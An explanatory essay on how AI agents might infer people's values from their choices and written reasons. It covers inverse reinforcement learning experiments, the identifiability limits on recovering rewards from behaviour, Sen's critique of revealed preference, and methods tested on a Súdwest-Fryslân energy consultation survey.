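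Getting people to supply exact numbers is harder. The paper suggests asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the logistic formula, so that ratings of 4 and 3 would give a *y* of 0.73. In Súdwest-Fryslân, this would take a lot of residents' time, because they would have to rate energy plans separately on landscape, cost-effectiveness and each of the other values.

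### Learning the weights

The second algorithm keeps the grounding fixed and estimates one person's weights. It uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes people usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

The program starts with random weights for the separate values and uses them to combine the values' rewards into a single reward function. It works out the policy that someone with those weights would follow, and calculates how often that policy would lead to each action in each state. It then compares these frequencies with the person's behaviour. If the person's behaviour does more for sustainability than the simulated behaviour, the program raises the weight of sustainability, and if the person's behaviour does less, the program lowers that weight. It repeats these steps until the simulated behaviour matches the person's as closely as possible.

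### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated agents whose weights they had set, so they could check the results against the correct answers.

In one simulation, a firefighter responds to a fire in a high-rise building by choosing among seven actions. The simulation has 1,200 states, which describe conditions such as the intensity of the fire, the number of people inside and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, which means good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. Evacuating people from a fierce fire in an unfamiliar building serves proximity but may be unprofessional, because it risks the firefighter's life.

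The other simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments as states. Its values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. A segment's sustainability depends on fuel consumption, its efficiency depends on travel time, and slower roads count as more comfortable.

To learn the groundings, the program received 10,000 comparisons of trajectories for each value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in the road network. The team then checked whether the learned grounding ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories in the same order as the true one, for several sets of weights. The rankings matched for over 98% of the firefighter pairs and 100% of the road pairs, where totals within 0.04 of each other counted as ties. The road network was an easy test, since the program received fuel use, comfort cost and travel time as inputs and only had to match each one to a value. The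 firefighter rewards followed rules that depended on the situation, so the 98% is the more impressive result. In both simulations, a formula calculated every comparison without error, which human raters could not do.

The program then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002. It also reproduced the routes of ten simulated drivers exactly, but it often got their weights wrong. The table shows five of the ten drivers.

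| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the top row did not care about sustainability, but the program gave it 15% of the weight. Driving on the faster roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel mostly take the same roads. The program could therefore shift weight between the two values without changing the routes. The mistake makes little difference as long as the agent only plans drives on those roads, but it could matter a great deal if the driver asked the agent to choose between a fast car that uses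 a lot of fuel and a slow one that uses little.

Real data would be harder to learn from in other ways too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated the agents, so they could give the program each agent's full policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. A driver's policy specified which way they would turn on every road in the network, while a real commuter might provide a few dozen trips between the same two places. The experiments therefore can't show how many observed trips the method needs. The simulated firefighters also chose their actions by the same formula the program used to predict them, so the program had a correct model of how their weights led to behaviour.

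### Evidence from real people

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published their 2026 method without testing it on real people making sequences of decisions, but their 2025 paper applied a similar approach to single choices. It used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The choices were hypothetical, so respondents did not have to pay for or take the routes they chose.

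The researchers chose time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort as the values. They made the comparisons for the grounding themselves, counting a quicker route as better for time efficiency and a cheaper one as better for cost efficiency. They counted a route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these, they left the comfort comparison to the program.

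A single set of weights for everyone matched an average of 80.7% of each person's choices, where guessing would match half. But the program put nearly all the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that, in unclear cases, it ranked routes as comfortable because people had chosen them. If so, part of what the program labelled comfort was whatever best predicted people's choices.

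With three sets of weights, the match rose to 84.5%. About 262 people fell into a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 into a time group and 38 into a cost group. The program had no information about why people were travelling, but 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of everyone surveyed, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group. These patterns are plausible, which suggests that the weights reflect something real. The weights may reflect the trip more than the person, though, since a business traveller whose employer pays for the ticket might choose the cheaper train on a family holiday. The same researchers have since extended this way of grouping people to sequences of decisions.

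In the same survey, when the program learned the grounding first and kept it fixed while learning the weights, as the 2026 method does, the match fell from 80.7% to 75.0%. The problem with options A, B and C may explain the drop, because the survey comparisons recorded only which route was better, not by how much. A neural network that ignored values matched about 96% of the choices, but the scores it learned agreed with the value comparisons no more than about half the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the network's advantage in matching choices may also come from its flexibility, which lets it fit quirks in these particular answers.

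*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to learn rewards from people's behaviour in an online game. Participants delivered soups and could give away some of their onions, and the researchers measured altruism by how many onions each participant shared per soup. The program learned a higher reward for altruism from participants who identified as Latino than from those who identified as White, which matched the difference in how much the two groups had shared. Unlike most learned rewards, this one was labelled, because the researchers had chosen altruism as a feature in advance.

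The participants' behaviour also depended on what had just happened to them. Those who received help from a computer-controlled player in the second round were significantly more altruistic in the third. A program that observed only the third round could easily infer that they valued altruism more than participants who had received no help did.

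## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a person values?

A household that installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. Liscio and colleagues use this example to show how little a choice reveals about the reasons for it. The household might have wanted to keep up with the neighbours. An agent that guessed sustainability and then recommended an expensive heat pump could be badly wrong.

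Watching the household for longer would help, but some uncertainty would remain. Even if the household always chose what was best for it, different rewards could explain the same choices, as with the driver who always took the ring road. The household may also make mistakes, so its behaviour depends on how it plans as well as on what it wants. And it may sincerely hold a value without acting on it.

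### Different rewards behind the same choices

Suppose the panels cost €6,000 and save the household €1,000 a year indefinitely, starting a year after the purchase. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per year, the savings are worth €1,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = €9,000. That is €3,000 more than the panels cost, so the household buys them.

A second household doesn't care about the savings, but having panels put up gives it a one-off pleasure worth 9. It also gains 3, so it buys them too. An agent that watched both households could not tell them apart.

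Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, give a general recipe for such pairs. Take any reward function *r* and any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and define

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*),

where *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the next one, and E is the average over the states that might come next. Over a whole trajectory, each *h* that one step adds cancels against the *h* that the next step subtracts. Only the *h* of the starting state is left, and that is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In the example, *h* is 10 for owning panels and 0 for not owning them. The reward for installing changes from −6 to −6 + 9 − 0 = 3, and the reward for each later year changes from 1 to 1 + 9 −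 10 = 0, which turns the first household into the second.

The difference becomes visible when the environment changes. If a company charged the same price for panels that broke after a year, the first household would refuse them and the second would buy them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this pattern holds generally for the usual models of behaviour. The ambiguity does no harm while an agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward, but nothing guarantees good results in a new one. This may be why the method works well for navigation, where the roads stay much the same and it probably matters little which of the equivalent rewards the model learned. Rawat and Rust describe a model with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended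 routes by 16–24%.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. If they also know the discount factor and how actions lead to new states, they can calculate all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In the solar example, a researcher who set the reward for keeping the panels to zero would conclude that the first household cared only about the purchase.

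A better solution is to observe people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

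An agent may not need to resolve the ambiguity, because some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. Both households would stop buying the panels if the price rose by more than €3,000, so a municipality could predict the effect of a subsidy without knowing which kind of household it had.

### When people make mistakes

These results assume that the agent knows how people turn their wishes into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that without this assumption, the agent cannot determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, even if it knows what that person would do in every situation.

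The argument starts from the premise that behaviour is the result of a planner applied to a reward function. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the person's policy, then *p*(*R*) = π. The agent observes only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

The next premise is that many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Suppose a household installs panels if a neighbour already has some, and otherwise waits. The table gives five explanations of this behaviour. The two middle columns show how much more the household wants to install than to wait, so a negative number means it would rather wait.

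| Explanation | A neighbour has panels | No neighbour has panels | How the household chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver who puts things off | +1 | +1 | Takes the better option if a neighbour went first, otherwise waits |
| Saver, reversed | −1 | −1 | Takes the worse option if a neighbour went first, otherwise waits |
| Conformist | +1 | −1 | Always takes the better option |
| Conformist, reversed | −1 | +1 | Always takes the worse option |
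| Household that wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Installs if a neighbour went first, otherwise waits, whatever the rewards |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but how an agent should help depends on which one is true. An agent that believed the first would remind the household to install panels before any neighbour did, while one that believed the second would try to keep panels off the roof.

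Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces that behaviour. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, since these planners can also produce whatever the person does there.

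When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's last premise is that this principle does not pick out the right pair of planner and reward. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Applying the planner to the reward generates the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The conformist, its reversal and the household that wants nothing come close to this minimum. The conformist, for example, needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines that give a reward of 1 to whatever the household does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the saver takes only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's real reward from its opposite.

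A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of one shopper's choices would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a definition of a mistake, but people judge what counts as one differently across cultures and sometimes from one moment to the next.

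Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step, that realistic pairs are more complex, as a conjecture. They prove the rest for programming languages in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. They also found that the problem remains when a program's running time counts as part of its complexity.

In physics, such a result would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post discussing the paper, points out that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. But an agent uses what it learns about preferences to decide what to do for someone, so it matters a great deal whether it has learned the reward or its opposite.

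Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge what others want and often agree. They say this is because people share "normative assumptions" about which wishes are likely and which choices are roughly sensible, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The argument therefore leaves open that an agent can learn values, but only if someone gives it assumptions that no behavioural data can test. Almost any sensible assumption would rule out the reversed households, which buy solar panels because they hate them. The saver and the conformist are harder to separate because both are believable.

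### Acting against one's own values

Describing behaviour as a planner applied to a reward still treats people as pursuing what they want, even if they do it badly. But people don't always act on the values they sincerely hold, a mismatch called the value-action gap. A household that cares about the climate may not install solar panels because it rents its home or doesn't have the €6,000 they cost. An agent that knows about these constraints can allow for them. The choice is harder to interpret when a household can afford the panels and believes it ought to buy them, but spends the money on a new kitchen. Perhaps it values the kitchen more, or perhaps it has failed to live up to its own standards. Inverse reinforcement learning with a nearly rational planner would infer that it values the kitchen more.

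Economists have long argued about a similar question. In revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a preference is a compact description of a person's choices. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, economists using the theory check whether choices are consistent with each other without asking about motives. Under its weak axiom, someone who chooses *x* when *y* is available should never choose *y* when *x* is available.

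The economist Amartya Sen gives a counterexample in which a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but, out of politeness, takes nothing when only one is left. This breaks the axiom because the guest has chosen an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple. Yet anyone who knows about manners can see that the guest is consistent.

Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that behaviour is an important source of information about preferences but not the only one. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), he distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and helping them also makes you feel better. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting on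 commitment as choosing an outcome one does not subjectively prefer.

A household might buy solar panels because it thinks burning gas is wrong, even though it expects to lose money on them and takes no pleasure in them. An agent that treated the purchase as evidence of what makes the household better off would be mistaken. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. A single learned reward function has the same problem.

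Defenders of revealed preference have replied to Sen. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, agrees with him that one must look at people's motives to tell whether they are inconsistent, but denies that this undermines standard theory. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, reports that newer defenders call Sen's objections harmless because the theory never denied that people have motives. One could also keep the axiom by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options.

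These answers work well for an economist who wants to predict how many apples or solar panels people will buy. They help an AI agent less, because it needs to know why a person made a choice. Someone also has to know about manners before they can treat taking the last apple as a different option from taking one of several.

### What could narrow the possibilities?

The usual assumption that people are roughly rational, with random errors, rules out the reversed households. But Skalse and Abate found that even a slight error in the assumed discount factor, or in the model of what actions lead to, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a household that only wants to save money has a discount factor of 0.8. It values the savings from the panels at 4, less than the price of 6, so it doesn't buy them. An agent that assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would calculate a gain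 of 3 from buying, and conclude that the household has some objection to panels worth at least that much, such as hating how they look.

An agent could instead use what psychologists know about particular biases. A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with two rewards of different sizes within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, because someone who enjoys danger might take the same path.

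People also plan with simplified pictures of their situation. A household might ignore that solar panels produce less as they age. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) proposes that the observer infer this picture along with the reward. This is more realistic, but the observer then has one more unknown to work out from the same behaviour.

Researchers can also learn how people err by studying tasks with a known goal. In professional tennis, for example, researchers can reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game, and Rawat and Rust report that they could therefore infer what servers believed about their chances with different serves. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues use examples with known rewards to train a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards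 from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers could record the mistakes volunteers make when told to minimise an energy bill, but they would have to assume that people make the same mistakes when choosing panels for their own homes.

Another approach is to keep every reward function that fits the behaviour. Suppose installing panels scores 0.3 on thrift and 0.9 on sustainability, while waiting scores 0.6 and 0.2. If a household installs panels and always picks the best option, its weight for thrift, out of a total of 1, can be anything from 0 to 0.7. If its choice might fall short of the best option by up to 0.1, the upper limit rises to 0.8.

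Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer a set of possible rewards from the behaviour of several imperfect people at once. Each person has a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best, and the method keeps only the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges this set. They also prove that the set can closely approximate the rewards that would explain ideal behaviour, even if nobody behaves almost perfectly, as long as the demonstrations cover enough situations.

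This approach makes uncertainty explicit, but it depends on the declared limits being right and on everyone sharing the same true reward, which is unlikely for a whole town's households. A reward that is equal for all actions always stays in the set, so the agent needs another rule to exclude it. The limits also don't always rule out reversed rewards. If both situations in the table are equally common, the saver and the reversed saver each make the wrong choice half the time, so any limit loose enough to admit one also admits the other.

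Evidence about how people reason could help distinguish between motives that fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she worked out her chances from the cards and called because they were good, she probably wants the money. If she took Bob's confidence as a sign that he had the better hand and called anyway, she probably wants him to win. An observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which, but only by correctly interpreting what goes on in her head.

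An agent can also direct people's attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the agent asks people for new demonstrations that focus on features they had neglected. The method assumes that people's underlying reward stays the same and that they handle a feature more reliably when asked to attend to it. A household that had ignored running costs could choose again with those costs in mind, but the agent would have to assume that the question had not changed what the household wanted.

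What people say is the most obvious extra evidence. Liscio and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's argument as one reason for using residents' written reasons as well as their choices. But speaking is also behaviour, so the argument applies to it too. A reversed saver could say that it wanted to save money precisely because it did not want to. Words therefore help only if the agent assumes that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of someone's biases, but it doesn't close the value-action gap, because a household can mean what it says about the climate and still buy the kitchen.

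## What should an agent conclude when choices and stated reasons conflict?

Suppose a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân gives 30 of their 100 points to letting the market decide energy policy. Annotators marked cost-effectiveness in support of this option more often than any of the other four values used in the experiments, so an agent that saw only the points might guess that the resident wants to save money. But the resident writes that somebody has to take charge and that companies are best placed to do it, and doesn't mention money. The agent has to decide how much to rely on the points and how much on the written reason.

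Liscio and colleagues distinguish two causes of such conflicts. The agent may have made a mistake, such as finding the wrong value in the reason, which the resident can correct. Or the resident's choice may really conflict with what they wrote, perhaps because they connect values with options differently from other people, or because of the value-action gap. Liscio and colleagues suggest helping such residents to reflect, and letting them change their points or add reasons.

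The Súdwest-Fryslân survey is a useful test case because it recorded both choices and reasons. The organisers asked residents what they found important for future decisions on energy policy, and offered six options developed with 45 citizens. Participants could write a reason for each option they gave points to. The 876 who wrote reasons gave fewer than four each on average. For the other 500 participants, an agent would have only the points.

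The experiments used only five of the annotators' 18 values. Necessity, the view that certain technical steps have to happen, had 431 mentions, more than cooperation or self-determination. Liscio and colleagues left it out because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. If a resident wrote only that a step was unavoidable, the methods below would therefore treat that resident as having mentioned no values.

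### The case for trusting reasons

Liscio and colleagues give stated reasons priority over choices. They base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing tends to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. They infer that if residents thought about their values before dividing their points, those values should appear in their explanations.

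*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, gives the example of Alice, who values online privacy. When her friends discuss sharing sensitive pictures with large groups, we would expect her to bring up privacy. If she never treats privacy as relevant to any decision, she probably doesn't value it. But she might value privacy and still post a photo of herself giving a conference talk, because on that occasion she cares more about recognition.

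If Alice explained why she posted that photo, she might not mention privacy. That would be weak evidence that she doesn't value it, though never mentioning it over years of discussions would be good evidence. The survey reasons are more like her explanation of the one photo, since each resident wrote only a few, all about one subject.

Deliberation is also only one part of Scheffler's account of valuing something for its own sake. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists three other conditions: the person must believe the thing is valuable, be prone to feel emotions about it, and experience those emotions as appropriate. A resident could easily mention cost as a practical limit without meeting these conditions.

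Kubala argues that people can value things they don't believe to be valuable. In one example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in a football tournament. He starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the players and is disappointed when Germany loses, yet he still denies that following football is worthwhile. If someone asked Rafael to justify an evening in the pub, he might say he wanted to see his friends. An agent could learn more about what Rafael values from his behaviour than from his stated reasons.

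### Do people know their own reasons?

A more familiar objection is that people decide first and explain later. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral choices come from intuition, not from reasoning. Liscio and colleagues reply that they treat valuing as deliberation to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a reasonable aim for a council, which has to defend its policy in public, but it doesn't help an agent that has to predict which plans a resident will accept, because a reason invented after one choice may be a poor guide to the next.

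*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed how readily people can invent reasons. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate how much they agreed with 12 moral statements, from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed mass surveillance of email now appeared to support it. The researchers asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them. Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, and 53% of them argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice, but 31% of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale.

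The experiment shows that people can argue for a view they rejected minutes earlier, but not that they usually invent their reasons, since an ordinary survey doesn't switch anyone's answers. Hall and colleagues also point out that the result is hard to reconcile with Haidt's theory, because people with strong moral intuitions should have felt that the reversed answers were wrong.

The effect extends to politics. In a Swedish election study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), participants detected no more than 22% of altered answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test in Argentina, where people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. An agent might therefore learn something by asking residents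 how sure they are of what they wrote.

Other evidence suggests that people know a good deal about why they choose what they do. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

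Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' estimates of the weights were clearly worse than the choosers' own reports, so people seem to know something about their reasons that others can't work out from their choices. In the two studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single attribute. A resident who mentions only leadership may have told the agent everything that mattered to them.

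Accurate reports were probably easier to give in this task than they would be in a public consultation. Participants saw every attribute in a table, knew to pay attention to how they chose, and answered on ready-made scales. Morris and colleagues also warn that in social choices, people may not want to admit what influenced them. For example, a resident who fears that turbines will lower the price of their house might write about the Frisian landscape instead.

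### Five ways to estimate a ranking

To estimate a person's values from the points they give each option, an agent needs to know which values each option serves. Liscio and colleagues counted a value as relevant to an option if annotators had marked it in at least 20 reasons for that option, across all participants. In the table below, 1 means relevant and 0 means not relevant. The column headings show how one imaginary resident divided 100 points, and the last column shows the resulting scores.

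| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents do it (20) | Market decides (30) | Large-scale generation (20) | Storage (0) | Major supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

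The simplest method uses **choices alone**. It scores each value by adding up the points the resident gave to the options relevant to that value. Leadership is relevant to the first three options, so its score is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. Cost-effectiveness ranks first, followed by cooperation, landscape, leadership and self-determination.

An obvious weakness of this method is that cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every resident, however they divide their points, because it is relevant to all six options. No other value can score higher. The table also doesn't account for how often people gave each reason. Annotators marked leadership almost nine times as often for the municipality-led option as for the resident-led one, but a point for either option adds the same amount to leadership's score.

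The method that uses **reasons alone** counts how many times the resident mentions each value in their reasons. Suppose this resident wrote only one reason, for the market option, and mentioned only leadership in it. Leadership then ranks first, and the other four values tie for second.

The remaining three methods combine the two kinds of evidence. One uses **reasons as tie-breakers**. If a resident had divided their points as 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation would both score 80. If that resident mentioned cooperation in any of their reasons and leadership in none, the method would rank cooperation higher. It would not change the ranking for the resident in the table, whose scores are all different.

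Another method gives **stated reasons priority over choices**. It looks for a value the resident mentioned that ranks below values they did not mention. It then assumes that, for this resident, the table wrongly links those unmentioned values to the option they were explaining.

For the resident in the table, the calculation has three steps:

1. The reason for the market option mentions leadership, which scores 60. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape all score higher, but the resident did not mention them.
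2. The method changes the market entries for cost-effectiveness and cooperation from 1 to 0. The entry for landscape is already 0. Self-determination ranks below leadership, so there is no conflict to resolve.
3. It adds up the points again. Cost-effectiveness loses the market's 30 points and falls from 100 to 70, and cooperation falls from 80 to 50. The scores, in the order of the table, are now 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30.

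Leadership has moved from fourth place to third without gaining any points. It still ranks below cost-effectiveness and landscape, which the resident never mentioned, because the resident's points for other options continue to count towards those values.

The method can remove links between values and options, but it can't add them. Suppose someone gives points to energy storage because neighbours could share a battery, a reason that reflects only cooperation. If cost-effectiveness ranks above cooperation, the method removes the link between cost-effectiveness and storage. But the table has no link between cooperation and storage, so those points don't count towards cooperation.

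The fifth method treats **reasons as specific to one option**. Suppose the resident in the table had instead given leadership as the reason for their points to the municipality-led option, and self-determination as the reason for their points to the resident-led option. The table links both values to both options, so the first reason would suggest that leadership matters more and the second would suggest the opposite. The method removes the link between self-determination and the municipality-led option, and the link between leadership and the resident-led option. Leadership then falls by 20 points to 40, and self-determination falls by 10 to 20.

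Liscio and colleagues also tested a combined method, which first treats reasons as specific to one option, then gives them priority over choices, and finally uses them to break ties. For the resident who mentioned only leadership, the result is again 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30. Cost-effectiveness and landscape remain tied because the resident mentioned neither.

All these methods treat any mention of a value as support, but a resident might write that they chose large-scale generation despite the damage to the landscape. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that options can also harm values and that their methods would need to change to represent this.

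### How well the estimates matched human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the survey and had previous knowledge of values read residents' points and written reasons, without seeing the methods' estimates. For up to four pairs of values per resident, they said which value the resident ranked higher, that the two were equal, or that they did not know. The researchers chose the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods disagreed.

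The evaluators made 1,047 judgements and said they did not know in 281 of them. They gave usable judgements on the same comparison 269 times. Although they had read the same reasons and seen the same points, they agreed about what the resident valued in 122 of these cases (45%, kappa = 0.247).

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as using choices alone did. Using choices alone therefore matched at most 46 of the 122, while random guessing among the three possible answers would match about 41. But the comparisons came from cases where the methods disagreed, so using choices alone might do better on a random sample of pairs.

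Siebert and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.31 in the earlier version. They also linked cooperation to large-scale generation in their table, although annotators had marked cooperation in only 17 reasons for that option, below the threshold of 20. Liscio and colleagues' table doesn't include this link, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving reasons priority over choices. On its own, treating reasons as specific to one option did slightly worse than using choices alone, and breaking ties barely changed the rankings. Reasons alone did nearly as well as the combined method, so the points added little. Liscio and colleagues also tried the combined method's steps in another order and kept the order that gave better results, which may have given the method a small advantage.

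A more serious problem is that the evaluators read the same reasons that the best methods relied on. If a resident wrote about the landscape to hide a worry about house prices, both the evaluators and the methods would probably conclude that the landscape mattered to the resident, and their agreement would count as a success. No resident checked the evaluators' judgements or the methods' estimates. Liscio and colleagues accept that relying on third parties limits their results, and say that asking the participants themselves would be the most effective solution. Observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments were worse than the choosers at identifying what had mattered, which is another reason for caution.

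The choice of method could change the advice a council receives. When Liscio and colleagues averaged the rankings across residents, leadership came first in the rankings based only on reasons but tied for last with self-determination in those based only on choices.

The average ranking from choices may reflect how many options the table links to each value more than what residents care about. It puts cost-effectiveness first, then landscape, then cooperation, with self-determination and leadership last. The table links these values to six, five, four, three and three options respectively, which gives the same order. Leadership may therefore have come last because it was relevant to few options rather than because residents cared little about it.

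Other researchers built on these estimates in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, which uses the 876 residents' value systems from the best-performing method. It also treats each resident's table of links as their own interpretation of how the options relate to the values. But all the tables started out the same, based on everyone's reasons, and the combined method removed only about five of the 21 links on average. Most of each resident's table therefore still describes the participants as a group.

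### Whom should the agent question first?

An agent could resolve some conflicts by asking residents what they meant, but people may avoid a consultation that takes too much effort. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed starting with the residents whose choices and reasons diverge most. They expected these residents' answers to reveal the agent's biggest mistakes and improve its estimates for everyone.

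The approach builds on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label next so that it can learn from fewer of them. Here the program was RobBERT, a Dutch language model with 125 million parameters, which had to recognise the five values in residents' reasons. Trained on all the available data, it scored 0.64 on micro-F1.

In the experiment, the program began with labelled reasons from 10% of the available participants. It predicted the values in everyone else's reasons and estimated two rankings for each person, one from choices alone and one from reasons alone. It then selected the 39 people whose rankings differed most, received the correct labels for their reasons, trained again and repeated the process.

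The program compared two rankings using the Kemeny distance, which is a sum over every pair of values. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put the values in opposite orders, 1 if the values tie in only one ranking, and 0 if the rankings agree. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

For the resident who mentioned only leadership, the distance between the two rankings is 12. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape rank above leadership based on choices alone but below it based on reasons alone, and these three reversals add 6. Leadership ranks above self-determination in both rankings, which adds nothing. The other six pairs contain only values the resident didn't mention. They tie in the ranking from reasons but not in the ranking from choices, so they add another 6.

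Half of this resident's apparent conflict therefore comes from saying little. If their choices produced no ties, someone whose reasons mentioned none of the five values would have a distance of 10, above the survey average of 8.0. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy tended to select people who had written fewer reasons than average.

They compared the strategy with choosing people at random and with choosing the reasons whose labels the program was least sure about. With all three strategies, the program improved at about the same rate, and its F1 score approached 0.64 once it had trained on roughly 30% of the reasons. The estimated rankings also improved similarly. With about 15% of the data, choosing the reasons the program was least sure about gave slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

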